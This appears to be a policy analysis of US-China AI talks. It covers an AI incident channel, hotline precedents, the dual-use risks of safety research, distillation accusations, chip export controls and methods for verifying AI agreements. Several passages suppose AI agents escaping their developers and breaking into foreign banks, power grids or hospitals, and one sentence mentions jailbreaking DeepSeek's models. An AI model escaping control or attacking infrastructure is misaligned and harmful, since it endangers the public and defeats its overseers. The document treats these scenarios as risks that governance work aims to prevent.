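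Officials in Beijing could see the message as a cover story. Khalid cites a June report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, so a Chinese official would have some grounds for doubting that an American model had broken in by accident. An American request for the bank's records to help find the fault could look like more spying. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche made the general point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, so they could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

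Beijing has more reason to believe the message if it arrives before Chinese officials have found the intruder, because an attacker would seldom give away its own operation. Suppose the officials at first consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and that a government would send such an early warning in 60 percent of accidents and 5 percent of attacks. The warning then raises the probability of an accident from 50 percent to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92 percent. Once the Chinese have traced the intruder, a guilty government would probably claim an accident too. If innocent governments would do so 95 percent of the time and guilty ones 80 percent, the claim raises the probability only to about 54 percent.

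So the Americans lost most of their credibility between hour 4 and hour 8. They could have kept it by sending a vague warning at hour 4 that an agent had escaped and nobody yet knew where it had gone. But warning that early would also mean sending many warnings about agents that never reached China.

### What happened on the Moscow line

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on that link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Americans had needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Ruhl recalls that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and the ambassador could only hope the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The new link carried typed messages, which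 gave leaders time to think and made translation mistakes less likely.

The line's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the line to tell Moscow why, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the Americans were joining the war. This is the closest precedent for an AI alert, because one government explained its own alarming behaviour before the other had to guess the reason.

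The hotline between Washington and Moscow did not stop deliberate aggression. When President Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers between American and Soviet warships, which had been aiming weapons at each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned mock attacks, set common signals and brought naval officers together every year to review complaints. In October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war and avoided a serious collision. The officers also kept meeting when relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The rules helped captains who wanted to avoid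 collisions, but they did not prevent deliberate ones. In 1988, Soviet captains followed orders to bump two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Ruhl's preferred model is a third agreement, from 1971, in which each country promised to report nuclear accidents immediately and give notice of some missile launches. He wants an AI version to include notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Such notice would be much harder to get than accident reports, because companies and armed forces keep these plans secret from rivals.

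### Calls to Beijing

The obvious objection to an incident channel is that Beijing won't pick up the phone. It has a good deal of history behind it.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The two countries' presidents had shared a direct line since 1998, and their armed forces had an agreement to consult on safety at sea. Yet American diplomats spent the day phoning Chinese officials who would not take their calls, and the ambassador got his first meeting with a senior official about 12 hours after the collision.

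The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained that American calls on a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

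As the ministry's explanation suggests, Chinese officials often treat contact as something that good relations make possible, and withhold it to show anger, while American officers think a crisis line is most useful when relations are at their worst. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several kinds of military talks, including those on safety at sea, and senior contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in Woodside. Some Chinese strategists also argue that crisis lines, like seat belts for a speeding driver, make it safer for American ships and planes to come close to China.

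Another problem is that a Chinese officer on duty cannot speak for the Communist Party's leaders and may find it safer to say nothing until they have agreed on a position. That can take hours, which may be too long for a bank to wait.

China does sometimes answer American calls. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl recounts that General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told his counterpart he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack. Milley was calling to reassure China, whereas Austin called after the United States had shot something down.

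An AI alert about the sender's own model is more like Milley's call. It gives the receiver useful information and requires very little of them, and a written warning can help even if nobody replies. At first, China would probably receive more of these alerts than it sent. So the objection is weaker when Washington is the sender.

The case against relying on warnings is much stronger when the accident is Chinese. The Chinese balloon entered American airspace on 28 January 2023, but China did not publicly explain that it had drifted off course until 3 February, a day after the Pentagon announced its presence. An early warning from China would have been more useful than the call it is remembered for refusing. If a Chinese agent shut down part of an American power grid, Washington would need Beijing to admit the failure within hours, and nothing in the record suggests that it would.

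The two governments also plan to improve the lines of communication between their militaries. According to ABC News, the memorandum they promised in September is meant to help prevent crises and improve communication during them. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's account of Shenzhen did not mention a signing. A military line would suit Ruhl's example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea.

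Cyberattacks are harder to assign to either the military line or the incident channel. Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomous weapons, nuclear systems and cyber weapons as the military uses of AI that might lead to a crisis. A navy can usually tell whose drone it has encountered, but a bank cannot tell whether an intruder came from an army or a start-up. Officials on the two lines would need to pass warnings to each other at once, or a message about the bank might reach the wrong ministry and stay there.

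### Designing the channel

**When to call.** Under Bessent's original threshold, a government would call only if an incident threatened national security. Calls would be rare, so people would take each one seriously, but a nervous government could nearly always persuade itself that an embarrassing accident didn't meet the threshold. Requiring a report every time an AI agent entered a system without permission would leave less room for excuses, but it would also produce many trivial alerts and regularly show China what American models can do.

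Nuclear safety offers a way between the two. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An international convention that year required governments to report accidents whose radiation might cross a border and affect another country's safety. An AI rule could likewise depend on an incident's effects. Each government would report an AI agent that had disrupted payments, power, hospitals or government networks in the other country, or that its developer could not stop. Officials could discuss lesser incidents at ordinary meetings.

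Bessent's phrase about a country's own models also leaves gaps. The developer of a downloadable model may never hear about an accident involving it. Ruhl imagines China discovering that a third country's model is behaving strangely and trying to get into critical infrastructure. A promise to warn the other country about any known AI threat would cover both cases, though governments would often have to reveal how they had learned of the threat.

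Engineers who answer a warning can explain within minutes what an AI agent did and how to stop it, but they cannot call off retaliation or credibly deny that their government is behind an attack. Political leaders can do both, but officials may hesitate to wake them. In 2013, the United States and Russia tried to combine technical and political contacts. Their computer emergency teams were to exchange technical data, and centres already staffed around the clock for nuclear notices would pass on formal warnings. A telephone line connected senior security officials.

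Godek and Elmgren propose something similar for China in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. A coordinating group would oversee civilian and military subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. Their model is the agreement on consultation at sea, because they think such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But the phone went unanswered in 2001 despite that agreement, and China cancelled the agreement's meetings, among others, in 2022.

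A simpler step would also help Chinese officials who lack the authority to send a warning themselves. Leaders in both countries could approve the wording of a first alert in advance, so that a duty officer could send it without asking anyone. The alert would say that an incident had occurred and name a technical contact, without admitting fault.

Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature. Such tests reveal broken equipment and unstaffed desks before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue more broadly that the United States and China need to talk regularly, and ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* suggests a working group that starts with information that is easy to share and builds up from there. The drawback of regular meetings is that an angry government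 can cancel them in protest. A government would have less reason to stop a daily test message, because doing so would attract no publicity and would make that government less safe.

A first alert needs only the time of the incident, the kind of system affected, whether the agent is still running and whom to contact, so it can leave out the model's instructions and the flaw the agent used. Senders would also be more candid if the receiver promised not to publish an alert or cite it as grounds for sanctions. But secrecy would help companies hide their failures from customers and Congress, so the promise should probably expire after a few weeks.

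The two governments may disagree most about the consequences for failing to report, which Yuyuan Tantian wanted to settle in November. Without penalties, a government can keep quiet about an incident, but a penalty also gives a government that has missed the deadline a reason never to report it. The Trump administration would probably resist penalties anyway. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Godek and Elmgren's proposal includes a milder measure, a joint review after each incident. American and Soviet naval officers held similar reviews every year, where they could ask each other about incidents that nobody had reported.

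## What talks could give away: safety techniques and chip controls

Opponents of talks particularly fear that American engineers might explain a safety method that also helps Chinese companies build stronger models, and that American negotiators might loosen export controls in return for promises about safety. Engineers could give away a technique by accident in a friendly meeting, but loosening export controls would require a decision by the US government.

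### How safety research can make a model stronger

Much AI safety research is dual use, meaning it can also make models more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives three examples: training from human feedback, tests of hacking ability, and interpretability research.

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. The developer uses those choices to train a second model to predict how highly people would rate any answer, then adjusts the original model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. The method works for any set of values,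 so a Chinese developer could use it to make a model follow the Communist Party's line.

A test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack. Suppose engineers build a practice network to test whether a model can break in, and a program that checks whether it succeeded. A developer could run the test thousands of times and reward the model whenever it broke in, and the model would get better at hacking.

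Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. They hope to learn, for instance, whether a model is deceiving its users. According to RAND, their discoveries have also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are because of export controls.

Even a method that improved only safety could increase the danger if it led people to take more risks. RAND compares this to giving a driver better brakes. If a technique halved an AI system's chance of failing, but China then used such systems in three times as many power stations, it should expect 50 percent more failures.

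Chinese researchers would probably work out most of these methods eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. Much of the knowledge is already public, though. For example, OpenAI published its work on human feedback. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China became American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers in 2017 and has remained so. Talks could leak only what is unpublished, such as new methods and the practical know-how that companies keep to themselves.

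### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a single American sentry. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

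Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. American officials shared the basic design, and John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech that December. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. RAND thinks it also helped that American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other before.

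China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused. By then, engineers had built the locks deep into the electronics of American weapons, so explaining them could have revealed a good deal about how those weapons worked.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its arsenal but not the locks. According to RAND, American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it felt surer of controlling them. Some Pakistani officials suspected that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. RAND argues that circumstances tended to favour sharing with both China and Pakistan, but that the lack of earlier contact between experts hindered it.

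Washington has a similar motive to share AI safety techniques. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked American hospitals, Americans would suffer for Chinese carelessness, just as they would have suffered if a Soviet officer had fired a missile without orders. The history of the locks also suggests that a general idea is easier to share than a finished design, and that specialists should get to know each other before an emergency.

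The comparison fails because AI safety techniques work differently from weapon locks. Training from human feedback changes the model itself and usually makes it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A lock also stays on the weapon, but anyone who downloads a Chinese model can try to remove its safeguards. Finally, a more efficient training method could help Chinese companies close a gap that McGuire put at eight months, while no lock could have helped the Soviet Union build more missiles.

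### What engineers could exchange

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas where rivals might cooperate: ways to verify claims about AI, shared procedures, shared infrastructure such as software and computing power, and tests of models. For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in jointly written software. They judged verification research and shared procedures less risky than infrastructure and tests.

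Shared procedures did well because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The researchers worried mainly about the politics, since governments and companies often push for standards that suit themselves. Shared computing power is riskier because a partner could use it to build something harmful.

The researchers based these judgements on reasoning rather than measurement, and they did not try to weigh the benefits. A somewhat risky exchange about tests could still improve safety more than a harmless one about procedures.

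The table ranks the subjects the two delegations might discuss, from safest to riskiest. The order is a judgement that draws on that study, RAND's preference for non-technical subjects and Singer's limits for testers.

| Exchange | What a rival could learn | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That a model failed, and roughly how | Leave out the flaw it used until someone has fixed it |
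| Risk-management procedures | Who can stop a release, and on what grounds | Leave out how companies guard their models |
| Test results | How capable a model is and where its safeguards are weak | Discuss only models already on sale |
| Test methods | How to measure a dangerous skill, which helps in training it | Describe the general design, but keep the questions and scoring secret |
| Safety training methods | How to make a model more obedient and more useful | Share only what a company would publish |
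| Model internals | How to copy or improve the model | Share nothing |

The risk of sharing a test depends as much on its subject as on the kind of information shared. Engineers could probably hand over a complete test for false or biased answers without much risk, while even a summary of a cyber test might reveal a weakness in American power grids. Some techniques for getting a model to perform its best in a test also improve its performance in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers have since built that instruction into some of their products.

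Incident reporting is among the safest topics in the table, and Americans have something to learn from China about it. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

MacCarthy and Schonander would include topics further down the table. They want the two governments to compare ways of aligning models with their users' intentions and keeping them inside safe environments. They also suggest working together on safeguards for models that anyone can download, which nobody yet knows how to make secure. That work is worth some risk, because Americans would benefit directly if the safeguards on downloadable Chinese models still worked after someone modified the models. They would not use the talks to press China to stop releasing such models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies.

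### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The United States and China are in dispute over companies distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

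In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six had sent American models millions of requests since late 2024. They evaded the American companies' regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. The agencies called distillation a legitimate technique. They also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, a weaker charge than ordering them.

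The advisory contains at least one error that looks careless. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. Chinese officials could use the error to cast doubt on the rest of the advisory, although it does not clear DeepSeek.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry rejected the charge as well, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory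 as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The complaint about a double standard is partly fair, because American developers trained their own models on books and articles without asking many of the authors. But using a common technique can still break a contract, so the ministry's answer does not settle whether the Chinese companies violated the terms they had accepted.

If the accusation is broadly right, Chinese companies can learn far more by questioning American models than their government could from talks. Refusing to talk would not stop this. American companies would have to stop it themselves by watching for suspicious accounts and, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive.

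The accusation is still a reason for care in the talks. Americans should assume that Chinese developers will hear whatever Chinese officials hear, and share only what American companies would be willing to publish. This would rule out sharing questions from unpublished tests. It would also rule out sharing ways to draw out a model's hidden reasoning, which would be especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model.

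Distillation also strengthens the case for sharing safeguards. A copied model can gain the original's skills without the filters and account checks that the American company uses. If Chinese developers are going to have models with those skills anyway, Americans are safer if the developers know how to control them.

The advice to alter answers could undermine safety testing. To assess models from both countries, researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab had to ask large numbers of difficult questions. An American company could mistake such testers for distillers and send them altered answers, which would make the results worthless. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on registered accounts for testing.

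### The case against trading chips for safety

In a chips-for-safety bargain, Washington would ease its export controls, as China has long demanded, and Beijing would promise stricter safety measures in return.

Singer wants Washington to reject any such bargain, as it did in 2024. He considers a grand deal to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan argues that the problem of making AI safe keeps changing, so a government has to want to solve it, and one that took part only to get chips would do the work half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose offering chips for safety, and they add that Washington should not use safety talks to limit Chinese AI.

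China could also break its side of the bargain once the chips were delivered and keep using them for years. If Washington ever did make such a deal, renting China computing power would be safer than selling it chips, because Washington could cut off access if China broke its word.

### The case for putting controls on the table

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 but has since changed his mind. He told The Wire China in the spring of 2026 that China was only about six months behind despite the controls. On an eight-day visit to China, he had some 30 conversations about AI, and Chinese people kept raising safety without being asked. He admits this was not a proper survey, and the translator of his book warned him that most people in the party wanted only to speed up.

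Mallaby wants an agreement like the one that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Under it, both governments would review models before release and stop companies from giving the most powerful ones away. He would not drop the chip controls first, but if Beijing wanted them loosened as part of the deal, he thinks that would be "a trade worth considering".

The Wire China also reports objections from two of his friends. Jack Goldsmith, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks a treaty would be harder to write for AI than for nuclear weapons, because harmful and harmless uses are so difficult to separate. McGuire expects the controls to matter more as AI needs more computing power.

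In 2025, Paul Triolo proposed a smaller concession in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He argued that the controls were blocking any international system for AI safety, and suggested building confidence by easing them on hardware for inference, which means running finished models. China agreed to a dialogue in September 2026 with the controls still in force, which weakens his argument. The concession would also be larger than it sounds, because AI agents rely on inference, and more of this hardware would let Chinese companies or hackers run more agents at once.

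The disagreement depends largely on how much the controls achieve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If he is right, China could double its supply by buying 2 percent of what American firms produce.

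Brookings considers it important whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, a question Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman raised in January 2026. If progress levels off, a lead of a few months matters less, and selling chips to keep a share of the Chinese market makes more sense. But AI has improved very quickly since January, which is a reason to keep the controls.

Mallaby's reasoning also has a gap. If the chip controls hardly hold China back, Beijing has little reason to accept limits on its best models in exchange for their removal. If the controls hold China back a great deal, Washington would be giving up something valuable for promises that may be hard to check.

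Recent sales suggest that the chips Washington is most willing to offer would win few concessions from Beijing. China can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own, AsiaOne reported. Beijing would probably want the best chips, or the machines for making them, before it accepted limits that harmed its interests.

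### What Washington has traded so far

The Trump administration has already used chip controls in bargaining, but not to get AI safety commitments from China. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned the controls "into something like a bargaining chip", and quoted Bessent calling the deal a "beta test" for other industries. That December, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025). By December the administration was also holding back new export controls for fear of upsetting the trade truce, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026).

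In November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the administration tightened the controls with a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

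The rule is some evidence against the fear that AI talks will lead Washington to go easy on chips. Bessent handles both AI and trade with China, yet his Treasury helped draft the rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

But the administration may have had other reasons for acting when it did. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under pressure over claims that his department had ignored chip smuggling. It added that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing just before such meetings, so he may have wanted something to give up later. Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, so he could also soften it without repealing it.

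China threatened countermeasures but received Trump warmly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of the Trump administration before the Miami summit. China could offer to extend the suspension of its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American industry needs. The suspension was due to expire in late November, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January.

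A swap of chips for metals or tariff cuts therefore looks more likely than one for safety commitments. In such a swap, China would get the chips without promising anything about how it would use them.

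## Whether commitments could be checked and would be kept

Many Americans expect China to sign an AI agreement and then cheat. How much cheating would matter depends on what a government could gain by it and how likely it is to get caught. A country might win a lasting military advantage by secretly training a much stronger model than its rival's, while secretly skipping safety tests on its chatbots would mostly endanger its own people.

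Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a rule from the theory of inspections. Suppose that a government caught cheating loses whatever it hoped to gain and pays a penalty as well. It will then cheat only if

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be 90 percent. So a commitment that nobody gains much by breaking needs very little checking.

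### Which agreements need checks

The table applies this reasoning to the main proposals. The entries are judgements.

| Proposal | What a government could gain by cheating | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Faster retaliation, but its leader would give up power to a machine | None for now |
| Warnings about AI incidents | It avoids embarrassment and claims for damages | None, because a true warning is useful by itself |
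| Shared safety tests | Its models look safer than they are | Each country repeats the tests on the other's released models |
| Stopping public models from helping terrorists make biological weapons | Its companies save money and release models sooner | Outsiders test the models |
| Keeping AI out of secret state biological weapons programmes | A better weapon | Inspections of laboratories and computers |
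| Limits on training | Possibly a lasting lead in AI | Strict checks on chips and data centres |

Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would require each country to stop its public models from helping users make them, and to keep its own laboratories from using AI to do so. The first promise is much easier to check. American testers can find out whether a public Chinese model refuses to help with a pathogen, as they did when they tried to jailbreak DeepSeek's models. They cannot see a model that runs on a few servers in a military laboratory. The United States and China have already promised not to make biological weapons, under a convention that has no inspectors.

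Nobody can check the nuclear promise either, but the two presidents have little reason to break it. With a limit on AI training, however, each government might want the other to comply while secretly breaking the limit itself.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The promise that Obama and Xi made in September 2015 covered the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying. If Chinese hackers copied the plans for a jet engine, Americans would have to show that the hackers were working for a manufacturer and not for the air force to prove a violation. The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

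The agreement provided for no inspectors, so much of the public evidence of compliance came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins. FireEye counted more than 60 Chinese intrusions in February 2013 but a handful in April 2016, according to China Digital Times (2016). The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, according to a FireEye summary reposted by Strategic Study India (2016). Thirteen Chinese groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan in the nine months after the promise. Fortune (2016) reported that hackers had installed back doors at American firms that year, although FireEye had no evidence that they stole data.

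People disagreed about why the intrusions fell. John Carlin, who had run the Justice Department's national security division, compared the American mix of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign", according to MIT Technology Review. Others doubted that commercial theft had ever been a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi had given up little. FireEye also mentioned Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces as a factor. Some hackers had moved on to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. One sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to show a rise or a fall.

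The timing suggests that American pressure or Xi's reforms mattered more than the promise, since the numbers began to fall around the time of the May 2014 charges against Chinese officers. But the promise may have helped keep them down. Segal wrote in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the dispute had become much less intense.

The improvement did not last. American prosecutors later alleged that employees of a Chinese security firm had stolen files about a commercial navigation product in January 2016, four months after the promise, though they did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign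 against companies around the world. China denied the accusations. Beijing may have lost its reason to cooperate once the two countries were in a trade war, or it may never have meant to stop for good.

Private companies could detect computer break-ins that inspectors weren't looking for. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, Porter (2017) saw a role for these companies in policing future agreements. AI companies could help in a similar way by reporting misuse of their models, as Anthropic did in 2025, but they can't monitor a rival government's computers.

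### Trade, fentanyl and arms control

China's trade deal with Trump in January 2020 was much easier to check, because customs officials count cargoes. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It bought less than 60 percent of the total it had promised, and less than it had bought before the trade war. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain some of the shortfall. China also kept many smaller promises, such as opening its market to more foreign financial firms. American officials could follow the shortfall in the monthly trade figures, but the Biden administration imposed no new tariffs over it. Harding and Smith's finding that China keeps promises that are easy to check therefore has at least one large exception.

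China kept its promise to ban the whole family of fentanyl drugs in May 2019, and direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. But Chinese suppliers then sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, who made the drug themselves. A narrow AI rule could fail in the same way if developers obeyed the wording but found another route to the same dangerous model. China also suspended cooperation on drug control over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed it only after the Woodside meeting. It has since restricted more of the ingredients.

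China has kept its commitments more reliably under treaties with inspectors. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since accepted hundreds of inspections. Its promises on missile exports were less reliable, and in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over missile technology sent to Pakistan. The evidence on nuclear testing is harder to judge. China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. Foreign instruments can easily detect a large explosion, but a very small one is hard to tell from other tremors.

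### Washington's record

Chinese officials have reasons to doubt American promises too. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. It also left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. A country that has already made concessions can lose as much when the other side openly leaves a treaty as when it cheats.

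Beijing's oldest complaint is about Taiwan. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. President Ronald Reagan wrote in a private memo that this depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and large sales continued. More recently, Beijing considered the US export-control rule on affiliates a breach of the trade truce. Washington issued the rule in September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, and suspended it after the Busan meeting.

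A better example from the American record is New START, the United States' last nuclear arms treaty with Russia. The United States said it stayed within the treaty's limits until the treaty expired in February 2026, even though Russia had stopped taking part in inspections.

Elections also make it uncertain whether the United States would keep its commitments. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the next president could drop the understandings with Xi just as easily. Senate approval would not entirely solve this, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate again. American courts, journalists and opposition politicians make it easier for Beijing to find out whether Washington is keeping a promise today, but not whether it will still keep it in five years.

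### Methods of checking

Most proposals for checking limits on AI start with chips, because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors would have to find out whether a government is telling the truth about its declared data centres and whether it has any others. Baker and colleagues think rival states could eventually do both, but engineers must first build many of the tools and test them by trying to defeat them.

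| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Secrets it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared data centres | Missing, extra or altered chips | Undeclared sites, and most of what the chips calculate | The site's capacity and security | Cameras and gate checks could start soon if governments agreed |
| Records kept by chips | Which program and data produced a model | Older chips, and chips whose security someone has broken | Models, data and code, if the protections failed | Probably years away between rivals |
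| Power meters | Training at a site that claims to do other work | Which model the chips are training | How busy the site is | Meters exist, but researchers have tested the newest method only in simulation |
| Tracking the chip supply | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold earlier, or made in a secret factory | Sales and customers | Fairly close for Taiwanese production, harder for Chinese |
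| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation | A project run by a few loyal people | Whatever an informant knows | Quick to set up, but doubtful in China |

**Inspections** need the host's permission, which the Soviet Union long refused. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. It suggests that AI inspectors could protect trade secrets by checking only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that passes through a data centre's gates as highly feasible within two years.

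Counting chips does not show whether a model is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors could tell some missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no equally accepted way to measure AI's future harm.

**Records kept by chips** would give inspectors the most information. A chip could sign a certificate stating which program and data it had used to train a model, and a secure computer could check the certificate without revealing the model. But the two governments would have to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million leading chips could cost $120 billion.

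A simpler feature would check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing such checks for export controls first and using them later for AI agreements. Beijing may resist them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features.

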